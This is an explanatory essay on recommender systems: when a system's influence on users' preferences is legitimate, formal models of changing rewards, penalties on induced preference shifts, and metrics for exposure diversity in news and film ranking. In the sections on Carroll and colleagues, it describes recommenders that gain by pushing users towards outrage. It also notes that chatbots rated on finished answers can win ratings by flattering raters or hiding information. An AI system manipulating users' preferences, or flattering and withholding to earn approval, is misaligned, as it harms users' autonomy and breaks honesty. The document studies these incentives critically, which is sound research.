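Whether users permitted a change in what they want may matter more than whether a change occurred, since people often welcome such changes. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable, and in a later essay of the same series that only some changes in values are legitimate. She asks how a change came about. It is hard to judge fairly whether the new values are better, because the person would judge by different values before and after the change.

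Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender supplies a long run of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She proposes judging such changes by how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either, and the platform chose the videos for commercial reasons and may have made it harder to stop and think.

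Being able to stop can't be the only test of whether a recommender respects its users' autonomy. Someone who books a month at a retreat that confiscates phones has given up the ability to change course, and may be glad of it. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and expects to learn from hard cases in parenting and education.

Preventing a change can also be wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract of the same argument, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose Daniel wants to learn to like jazz, but a music service notices that he skips it and stops offering it. The service hasn't changed his preferences, but it has made them harder for him to change by treating his present taste as final. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is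 valuable and so need room to change their minds. She also worries that explicit metrics can take away that room through what Nguyen calls value collapse.

Missing one genre matters little, since Daniel can still go to concerts, but the loss would be serious if the same profile also determined his books, his news and the people he met. A designer therefore can't protect autonomy simply by keeping everyone's preferences from changing.

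### A user whose preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. When the world is in state s and the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and the system collects a reward R(s, a, s′). The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward under a reward function that never changes.

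Their dynamic-reward version adds θ, the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the user judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action now affects the user as well as the world, through a transition probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so two versions of the same user can give one event different rewards.

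Suppose Martin's app chooses between two feeds over five steps. A news feed gives his initial self a reward of 1 per step. An outrage feed gives that self 0, but after one step it permanently replaces it with one who gets 3 per step from outrage and 0 from news. The numbers are invented.

| Feed and judge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, judged by the self present at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
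| Outrage, judged by the self present at each step | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| News, judged by the initial self | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Outrage, judged by the initial self | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outrage wins 12 to 5 if Martin scores each step as he experiences it at the time, but loses 0 to 5 if the original Martin scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every self the user could become. More data about Martin would make the numbers in the table more accurate, but it would not settle which total to use.

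We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change is a good one. The table would be identical if the outrage feed were a jazz course and the initial self were Daniel, bored in the first lesson and delighted afterwards, but most people would then prefer the total of 12. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which a different story about the same mathematical structure makes the influence seem desirable. The right way to judge a policy may therefore depend on facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the person chose the process.

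### How far ahead the system looks

Many recommenders optimise only for the next click. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over many steps. The reward is usually engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. According to Carroll and colleagues, such a recommender implicitly adds up rewards as the current self experiences them, so it would choose outrage in the example.

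Whether the system does better with outrage or news depends on how far ahead it plans. Over H steps, outrage earns 3(H − 1) and news earns H. News earns more over one step, by 1 to 0, but outrage earns more over two, by 3 to 2, and its lead keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for users who can change once and not change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could reach without it, every optimal policy will cause the change once the planning horizon is long enough. In Martin's case, the average is 3 after the change and 1 without it.

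A short horizon removes some of these incentives, since a system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a kind of influence that takes ten, but no single horizon removes every bad incentive. If the outrage feed had a catchy headline that gave Martin's initial self 1.5 at the first step, a system that looked only one step ahead would choose that feed too. A longer horizon can even help when the influence has a delayed downside. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

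### Eight ways to judge the same feed

Some proposed notions of alignment need a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues compare how a user's reward function develops under a policy with how it would develop under an "inaction policy", in which the system does nothing. The policy influences the user if the two differ. In Martin's case, we can treat the ordinary news feed as inaction and assume that it doesn't change him.

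The paper compares eight notions. The table shows how each one applies to Martin's two feeds and lists the problems that Carroll and colleagues find with it.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Result for Martin | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Outrage, 12 to 5 | The system gains by creating selves who are easier to please |
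| Final reward | The last self, who judges every step | Outrage, 15 to 5 | Earlier selves who objected have no say |
| Initial reward | The first self | News, 5 to 0 | Early preferences become locked in, and later selves may be miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed under inaction | News, 5 to 0 | It gives up on improving how the user would have developed alone, and bad influence can remain |
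| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, using only policies that don't influence the user | News, the only feed allowed | Good influence is forbidden too |
| Myopic reward | The self present now, for one step | News, 1 to 0 | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the self chosen | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still lead the user away from that self |
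| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | News, the only feed allowed | Often only inaction is allowed |

Final reward favours influence even more than real-time reward does. With only one step, real-time reward selects news, but final reward selects outrage by 3 to 1, because the user, once changed, approves in retrospect of the step that changed him. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. A chatbot can earn a good rating by answering well, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information.

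When the system judges by Martin's initial self, it gains nothing from pleasing any later self. But if he arrives already addicted to outrage, it selects outrage at every step, and if some outside event then helped him recover, it would try to bring the addiction back. The system can also still influence users under this rule. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, which is what his initial self wants. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original ambition. Someone who values commitment might defend the assistant for a while, but under this rule the poet's misery would never count, however long it lasted.

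ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, uses the idea of unambiguous desirability. A policy π is acceptable only if every reachable self θ rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for all θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ is used to evaluate every step. The system picks an acceptable policy for which any acceptable alternative that is better for one self is worse for another. Outrage fails because the initial self rates it 0 and news 5.

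Unlike a ban on all influence, this rule allows some improvements. Imagine a third feed of well-made explanatory articles. Martin's initial self rates it 1 per step, the same as ordinary news, but after one step on this feed he becomes a better-informed self who rates it 2 per step and ordinary news 1. The initial self is indifferent at 5 to 5, and the informed self prefers the explainers by 10 to 5. If the outraged self gets nothing from either, nobody objects and ParetoUD selects the explainers. But if the outraged self dislikes explainers even slightly more than ordinary news, he can veto them, even if Martin never becomes him, because the rule counts every self that some policy could produce. It seems odd to reject good journalism because it would displease a self that only the outrage feed could create.

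Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know all these reward functions and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the dispute about which self should count remains even with complete knowledge.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

An earlier paper turns one of these ideas into a method that a company could try. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before releasing it, and penalise the difference between the predicted shifts and those the designers consider "safe".

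A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from a log of what users saw and chose. The method represents the user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u and an item as a list of numbers x. Their dot product, u · x, is the user's engagement with the item. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the network until the choices its estimates imply match those in the log. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a slate of items, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

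The method uses two safe baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural preference shifts", meaning the preferences that the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random. The distance between a recommender's shifts and a safe baseline is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

which is large when people enjoy the items only because their preferences have moved. For Martin's outrage feed, D is 12 − 0 = 12, and for the news feed it is 5 − 5 = 0.

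In practice the researchers train the recommender to maximise engagement under the user's actual preferences, plus the engagement that the same items would get under each baseline. If all three terms have equal weight and random items would leave Martin as he is, news scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and outrage scores 12 + 0 + 0 = 12, so news wins. But an engaging enough feed can outweigh the penalty for shifting his preferences. If Martin's changed preferences made outrage worth 4 per step instead of 3, outrage would win by 16 to 15.

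Carroll and colleagues tested the 2022 method only on simulated users, so they knew the users' true preferences, which they could not have known in an experiment with real people. The simulated users all began with similar preferences and tended to adopt preferences that the recommender could satisfy more easily. The researchers also made the choices of users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender would benefit from shifting users toward those tastes. The next table shows the total reward over a session when the recommender trained on the simulated users themselves.

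| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the highest engagement by pushing users' tastes towards a single region. Users would have given the items a slightly negative value under their original tastes. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both baselines.

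Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and a company that worried about a 0.5% fall in watch time would be unlikely to consider that slight. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalised system was trained on the same three quantities that make up the sum. Stronger evidence comes from a version that learned only from a model of the users, as a real company would have to. Its true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that manipulative system look far less harmful than it was.

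### How people want their preferences to change

Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalising bad shifts, but they think the 2022 method is wrong to use random recommendations as a guide to which shifts are bad. Random items come from the catalogue, so if it is full of outrage, a "natural" shift might lead towards outrage. More importantly, some people want a recommender to change them. For a listener like Daniel, the method would treat a course in jazz exactly as it treats the outrage feed, because both produce the same numbers.

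They argue that a system can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only if it knows the user's meta-preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. People also have wishes about how they will change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to start liking them because of the dishes he is missing. People care about the process too, and generally welcome change through learning but resent change that others impose on them.

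Carroll and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that a large departure from it should prompt investigation, not automatic condemnation. A designer could also add the changes a user has asked for as another safe baseline. If Daniel told the service that he wanted to learn to like jazz, a shift towards jazz would then carry no penalty. A designer who does this concedes the objection, though, since the method works for Daniel only after someone has asked him how he wants to change.

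Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also tell users what it has inferred, such as a new taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. They concede that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences instead, and don't know how easy that would be. Meta-preferences can change, but they seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. A platform that asked Martin only once, at the start, would again be relying on his initial self, while one that asked him every month would eventually be asking the outraged self.

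The dynamic-reward model can't yet express such wishes directly, because its reward functions judge actions and events but not the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a future version could let them judge that change too. Suppose that Martin's initial self could impose a penalty c for turning him into the outraged self. Real-time reward would then favour news when 12 − c is less than 5, so c has to be more than 7. Over ten steps, outrage yields 27 and news 10, so c has to be more than 17. Enough later satisfaction can outweigh any fixed penalty, so a strict limit may work better.

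Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits of this kind. They think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always satisfies it. They also think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In their framework, a system still tries to improve the user's well-being, but only with policies that respect certain meta-preferences. One of these is "reflective endorsement", which requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not reject what happened. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, since the outraged Martin would endorse everything.

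*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also proposes a limit called "bounded influence", which could help with that. It compares the preferences a user would probably have under a policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference over time and the change at each step. A feed that transformed Martin in a single step would exceed the cap. An intensive jazz course that Daniel had signed up for might exceed it too, unless the limit made an exception for changes that people request. Somebody also has to choose the baseline and the size of the caps. The proposal is a theoretical sketch and has not been tested on users.

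### Evidence from real users

These models assume that recommendations can change what people want, and psychology gives good reason to expect some effect. Kanwal and Tran review research that found people tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak. A recommender that gets someone to click could therefore strengthen the preference that the click seems to reveal. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that this could become a runaway feedback loop, but it cites only theoretical work as evidence for the loop.

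*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) tests this more directly. People rated songs they already liked or disliked after a system gave a "like" or "dislike" cue for each one. One version of the system was accurate 80% of the time and another 20%. The cues affected people's ratings, and dislike cues had a stronger effect when people trusted the system more. But people also learned, without being told, that the 20% system was usually wrong, and they came to expect more from songs with its dislike cues than from songs with its like cues. This suggests that users adjust to how reliable a recommender has been and don't simply accept its cues. The experiment measured responses to cues about songs, so it doesn't establish that months of recommendations would change anyone's taste in music.

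Some users may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and calculates how far those opinions move in the short and long term. If many real users do this, simulations with passive users will exaggerate the danger. However, the paper's analysis is mathematical and doesn't measure how common such users are. Few people change their feed settings, which suggests that active resistance may be rare, although ignoring a post takes less effort than changing a setting.

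Researchers have run larger experiments on other outcomes. Kanwal and Tran cite a study of 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the emotional content of people's feeds very slightly shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. They also cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Field experiments that re-rank feeds have also measured political attitudes. But a change in mood or opinion could be welcome or unwelcome, and researchers can't tell which without the person's own view of it.

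In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and in 2024 they still left work with real human data for the future. The 2025 song experiment shows that such influence is possible, but not how much of it a commercial feed produces. To measure that, a platform could ask people how they would like their interests to develop, assign them at random to different rankings for several months, and then return everyone to the same feed. If tastes still differed between the groups, the researchers could show participants how their feeds had been ranked and ask whether they wanted to keep the tastes they had acquired. Both sets of answers would be needed, because Martin would first answer as someone interested in his town council and might later answer as someone glad to have lost that interest.

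## Which kinds of diversity can a ranking preserve, and how?

A feed that keeps offering what a person already likes may never give them the chance to develop other interests. One remedy is to build variety into the ranking. Researchers call the variety of items, sources or viewpoints that a system shows its users "exposure diversity". They use the term for several things they measure, and improving one can make another worse.

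*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) uses the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Suppose her streaming service can recommend ten films. It would draw on as many genres as possible to make the films differ from one another. It would choose seven romances and three action films to reflect her interests in proportion. It would leave out films she already knows, whatever their genre, to offer her novelty. Coverage, the share of the catalogue that reaches at least some viewers, depends on all viewers' lists, so the service can't ensure it through hers alone. A news service may care most about whose opinions appear, which genre labels don't record.

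### Variety within a list

The usual measure of variety within a list is the average pairwise distance, also called intra-list distance. A designer chooses a function d(i, j) for how different two items are, adds it up over every pair in a list of N items and divides by the number of pairs:

average distance = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Ten films make 45 pairs. If d is 1 for two films of different genres and 0 for two of the same genre, a list of seven romances and three action films has 7 × 3 = 21 mixed pairs and scores 21/45, or about 0.47. The table compares four possible lists for Steck's viewer. Its last column shows how far each list departs from the proportions in her history, where 0 is a perfect match.

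| Ten recommended films | Average pairwise distance | Divergence from her history |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 0 | 1.13 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| One from each of ten genres | 1 | 1.64 |

The most varied list fits her interests even less well than the all-romance list. Neither column shows whether she has already seen the films or whether the service recommends the same ten to everyone.

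Choosing a distance function also means judging which differences matter. News recommenders often compare articles by their words or topics (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020, *Recommenders with a mission*). An article for a tax cut and an article against it share most of their vocabulary, so a distance based on words would treat them as near duplicates. With a distance based on topics, ten articles on ten topics would score as diverse even if they all quoted the same party.

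A service can add variety by re-ranking the candidates that its recommender has already scored. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method for search engines called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one item at a time. At each step it takes the candidate i with the highest value of

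λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of i to the most similar item already chosen)

At λ = 1 this is an ordinary ranking by relevance, and at λ = 0 only dissimilarity counts.

Suppose the candidates are two romances with relevance 0.90 and 0.85 and an action film with relevance 0.60. Films of the same genre have a similarity of 0.8, and films of different genres have a similarity of 0.1. The romance with relevance 0.90 ranks first. With λ = 0.7, the other romance then scores 0.595 − 0.24 = 0.355 and the action film scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the action film takes second place. If λ is above about 0.74, the other romance takes second place instead.

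Carbonell and Goldstein tried the method on five undergraduates without telling them how its ranking differed from one based on relevance alone. Four of the five chose the method for a search task. The students preferred it for getting an overview and relevance alone for looking at closely related documents. This distinction is sensible, but five people are too few to establish it.

Maximal marginal relevance can fail to keep genres in proportion. The penalty depends only on the most similar film already in the list, so once the list contains one romance and one action film, another film of either genre gets the same penalty of 0.8. Relevance alone then determines which films are added, and if the remaining romances are more relevant, the viewer gets nine romances and one action film.

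*Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, by Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), takes its approach from investment. If people's ratings of two films tend to rise and fall together, recommending both is risky, because a wrong guess about one is probably a wrong guess about the other. The method looks for the list with the highest expected total rating under the least favourable assumptions the data allow. On three public datasets, it produced more diverse lists than earlier selection methods at the same accuracy. The method uses variety to guard against bad predictions, so a service that predicted perfectly would have no reason to provide variety.

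### Keeping interests in proportion

A service that ranks for accuracy can easily recommend ten romances to Steck's viewer, who chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30%. If the service knows only her preferred genres, always guessing romance is right 70% of the time. Guessing each genre as often as she watches it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Knowing more about individual films doesn't necessarily make the list more varied. In a public set of film ratings, Steck found that viewers of a genre were about 2.1 times as likely to watch its most popular film as its tenth most popular. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so she is more likely to watch even the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film.

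Steck calls a list calibrated if its genres appear in the same proportions as in the user's history. To measure the gap, he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(g) is the share of genre g in the history and q(g) its share in the list, then

divergence = Σ p(g) ln[p(g)/q̃(g)], with q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

The adjusted share q̃ mixes 1% of the history into the list, because otherwise a missing genre would make the formula divide by zero. A list of seven romances and three action films has q = p, so every logarithm is zero and so is the divergence. For ten romances, q̃ is 0.99 + 0.007 = 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action, which gives

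0.7 ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.003) ≈ −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Nearly all of the total comes from the missing action films, and its size depends on the 1% smoothing. With 0.1% smoothing, the same list would score about 1.82, so the measure is better for comparing lists than for expressing how bad one list is.

Steck's re-ranking algorithm maximises

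(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' predicted scores) − λ × divergence

so here a larger λ gives more weight to calibration. It adds whichever film raises this total most, then repeats until the list is full. Steck tested it on about 140,000 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. He hid some of the films each user had watched and measured recall, which reflects how many of those films the list recovered.

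| Weight on calibration, λ | Recall, top ten | Average divergence, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Reducing divergence by 60% lowers recall by only about 5%, but strict calibration cuts recall by more than half. Steck's argument that the step-by-step search gets reasonably close to the best list is also open to doubt. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) points out that the quantity the search maximises can be negative, and gives a case where the search ends far from the best list.

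The loss of recall may partly be an artefact of how researchers measure it. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) supposes that a viewer is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and for action with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing to her that evening, and the values of films of the right genre follow an exponential distribution. A list of ten romances has the highest expected total value of any ten recommendations. But she will watch only one film, so only the value of the best film on the list matters.

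With exponential values of average 1, the kth film of a genre raises the expected value of the best one by 1/k. The kth romance therefore adds 0.7/k to the list's value and the kth action film adds 0.3/k, so the first action film (0.3) adds more than the third romance (0.23). If we keep choosing the film that adds most, we end up with seven romances and three action films, worth about 2.37, compared with 2.05 for ten romances. The calculation relies on a convenient distribution, but the reason for mixing genres is general, since a tenth romance is of little use to someone who wants an action film tonight.

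Calibration preserves the variety a user already has, so it can also preserve a lack of it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations: Survey and Future Directions*, note that it can reduce diversity for someone whose history has only one theme, and that old preferences may no longer apply. Daniel, who wants to learn to like jazz, would get none from a perfectly calibrated service. Steck therefore suggests mixing the history with a second distribution that covers every genre:

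target = β × (broad mix) + (1 − β) × (history)

With ten genres, equal shares in the broad mix and β = 0.2, the viewer's target becomes 58% romance, 26% action and 2% for each of the other eight genres. Her history doesn't determine β, so someone has to choose it.

### Targets from theories of democracy

Pairwise distance measures how much items differ, but not why the differences matter. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes such descriptive measures from normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as including more voices in public debate. Which lists count as diverse depends on the goal. For example, Vrijenhoek and colleagues derive different requirements for a news recommender from four theories of what citizens in a democracy need.

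| Model of democracy | What the news should do | What the ranking should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people pursue the interests they choose | Topics and style that fit each reader, with little overlap between readers |
| Participatory | Equip people to take part in public life | Shared topics, articles at each reader's level, opinions in proportion to their prevalence |
| Deliberative | Get people to weigh opposing views | Shared topics, equal space for each opinion, a calm tone |
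| Critical | Give a platform to people who otherwise go unheard | Shared topics, more space for marginal opinions and minority voices, an emotional tone |

They propose five metrics to check these aims. Calibration works as in Steck's method, but can also cover an article's style and complexity. Fragmentation is 1 minus the overlap between the news stories that two readers receive, with more weight on the top of the list. Activation compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all available articles. Alternative voices compares how often the recommendations mention members of minority groups with how often they mention everyone else, relative to the available articles:

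alternative voices = (q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻)

Here q is the number of mentions in the recommendations, p is the number of mentions in all available articles, and the signs + and − stand for the minority and the majority. A value of 1 means the ranking has not changed the balance between the two groups.

The fifth metric, representation, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mix of opinions in the recommendations and a target mix. The target is the existing mix in the participatory model, equal shares in the deliberative model, and the inverse of the existing mix in the critical model. Suppose that 80% of the opinions in today's articles favour a new tax and 20% oppose it. Lower scores are better, and without smoothing, three possible lists score as follows.

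| Opinions for and against | Participatory target, 80:20 | Deliberative target, 50:50 | Critical target, 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

Each list is perfect under one theory. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the theories and leave the choice to each media company.

The metrics are harder to apply than to define. Software has to identify the opinions in an article and who holds them. Until it can do so reliably, the researchers suggest using politicians' parties as a stand-in. The metric for alternative voices requires a system to label people as members of minorities. Systems that infer gender from names, for example, usually allow only two answers and misclassify transgender people. The metric also counts a mention as a voice even if the article attacks the person mentioned.

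Most of the 2020 metrics ignore the order of the list, although readers pay more attention to the top. To correct this, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five ideas into one rank-aware form. Each position gets a weight that falls as the reader goes down the list, and the weighted articles give a distribution Q. The method compares Q with a chosen distribution P, such as the available articles or the reader's history, through the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

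M = (P + Q)/2

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both P and Q contribute to M, so a missing category never causes a division by zero. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the target is an equal split between government and opposition, and a list has two articles from each. If the four positions are weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and the government articles come first and second, the government's weighted share is 72% and the divergence is about 0.037. If the government articles come first and last, its share is 60% and the divergence falls to about 0.007. An unweighted measure would give both orderings a divergence of 0.

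Real recommenders also do well on some of these metrics and not on others. *D-RDW* (2025) compares several on a Danish news dataset. RP³β was among those that most closely matched readers' past categories and preferred complexity, but not among those whose mix of political parties differed most from the mix in the available articles. Whether such a difference is good depends on the target.

### Moving a whole newspaper towards a target

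Steck adjusts each list to one person's history. A newspaper may instead want its recommendations as a whole to match a mix its editors have chosen. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that doesn't require retraining the recommender.

Label shift is the statistical term for a change in how common each category is while the examples within each category stay the same. The method first adds up the recommender's predictions across all users to find the share p(c) that each category c currently gets. Editors then choose a target share t(c). For each user u, the method multiplies the predicted probability of article i by the ratio for its category and rescales the results to add up to 1:

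new P(i | u) ∝ P(i | u) × t(c)/p(c)

Suppose a newspaper has two readers. The model gives sport 90% of the first reader's probability and 30% of the second's, and politics gets the rest. Sport's overall share is 60%, and the editors want 50%. The method multiplies sport's probabilities by 50/60 and those for politics by 50/40, then rescales each reader's probabilities to total 100%. Sport now has about 86% for the first reader and 22% for the second. The sports fan still gets mostly sport, and the overall share falls to 54%, missing the target because the method rescales each reader's probabilities separately. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their correction approximate. They also include a setting from 0 to 1 that blends the new probabilities with the old.

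They tested the method on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, with 155 candidate articles and two targets. The editorial target copied the mix of categories in the editors' curated candidate lists. The equal target gave every category the same share, so music got as much space as news. The table shows each method at the setting that brought it closest to the target. Divergence is averaged over individual readers' top ten articles, and coverage is the share of candidates that at least one reader received.

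| Method | Editorial target: divergence | Editorial target: coverage | Equal target: divergence | Equal target: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 3.80 | 88.4% | 4.87 | 88.4% |
| Label shift, highest scores | 3.42 | 92.3% | 3.16 | 85.8% |
| Original scores, random draw | 2.06 | 100% | 3.89 | 100% |
| Label shift, random draw | 2.03 | 100% | 2.51 | 100% |
| Steck's method | 0.50 | 85.2% | 0.03 | 77.4% |

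The random draws favor articles with higher scores. They account for almost all of that version's improvement on the editorial target, since divergence falls from 3.80 to 2.06 without any label shift and to 2.03 with it. Steck's method gets much closer to both targets but uses fewer of the available articles.

Measuring divergence for each reader is perhaps an unfair test of a method that aims at the newspaper's overall mix. When Kruse and colleagues combined all readers' recommendations, label shift did better than Steck's method on the editorial target and worse on the equal target. But a newspaper can reach an overall balance by sending only sport to half its readers and only politics to the other half. A deliberative democrat would object that the two halves no longer share any topics, even if the balance satisfied an editor who counts categories.

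The researchers also measured how well the rankings placed articles that readers had clicked above those they hadn't. The editorial target slightly improved this ordering, while the equal target generally made it worse. So a normative target doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least when it resembles what editors already select. They tested only the versions without random draws, so the results don't show how much the draws reduce accuracy. All the data came from past behaviour, and the researchers leave the effects on live readers for future work.

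### Is there a filter bubble?

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 for the isolation he thought personalisation would produce. In his best-known example, two friends searched Google for "Egypt", and only one got prominent links about the revolution then under way. In 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five people of different political views and found only minor differences in their results. Both tests were too small to be strong evidence either way.

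Personalisation could narrow what people read without changing their opinions, so the two effects need separate evidence. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft studied the effect on reading using the browsing histories of 1.2 million Americans from spring 2013, focusing on 50,000 active news readers. Search engines and social media contributed to ideological segregation, but most of the reading came from direct visits to mainstream sites that leaned left or right. Readers' own habits seem to have mattered more than algorithms. However, the data are old, and people who seldom visit news sites may depend more on their feeds.

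In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested how video recommendations affect political opinions, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that imitated YouTube and varied whether its recommendations were politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's political attitudes. This is good evidence that a session of one-sided videos is not enough to polarise an ordinary viewer. It is much weaker evidence about someone who follows such recommendations every evening for two years, because the participants' exposure was short and an effect too small to detect after one session could become important as it accumulates.

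Contact with opposing views can also make people more polarised. In an experiment around the 2019 presidential debate in Argentina, Twitter users in politically segregated networks became more polarised when researchers encouraged them to interact with people of opposing views, and also when researchers had them leave Twitter temporarily. A designer therefore can't assume that a higher score for viewpoint diversity will make readers more tolerant, and needs to test this on real feeds.

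### Who may choose the mix?

A reader who enjoys celebrity news might object that she never asked a newspaper to improve her. A recommender that adds politics for her own good is paternalistic. Her objection largely holds under the liberal model in *Recommenders with a mission*, where a diet of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable as long as it expresses the reader's autonomy.

Defenders of diversity reply that every ranking already sets some mix. Steck's viewer chose an action film three times in ten, but a service that ranks for accuracy may show her none, which she didn't ask for either. Even a newest-first feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. A company that refuses to choose a target still produces a mix through its other choices, and may not know what it is.

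This reply shows that no ranking is neutral, but some mixes still respect the viewer more than others. Restoring her action films follows her own choices, while adding documentaries because the company thinks she ought to watch them does not. For films, the obvious solution is to let her set β herself, but few people use such controls, so the default would still matter.

News is different because what one person reads affects others. Stray and colleagues note that society may suffer if designers consider only individual well-being, and that informed users may be valuable to society as well as to themselves. A newspaper that adds election coverage for the sake of everyone the election affects isn't strictly paternalistic, because its reason isn't the reader's own good. But it still overrides her preference and needs to justify doing so.

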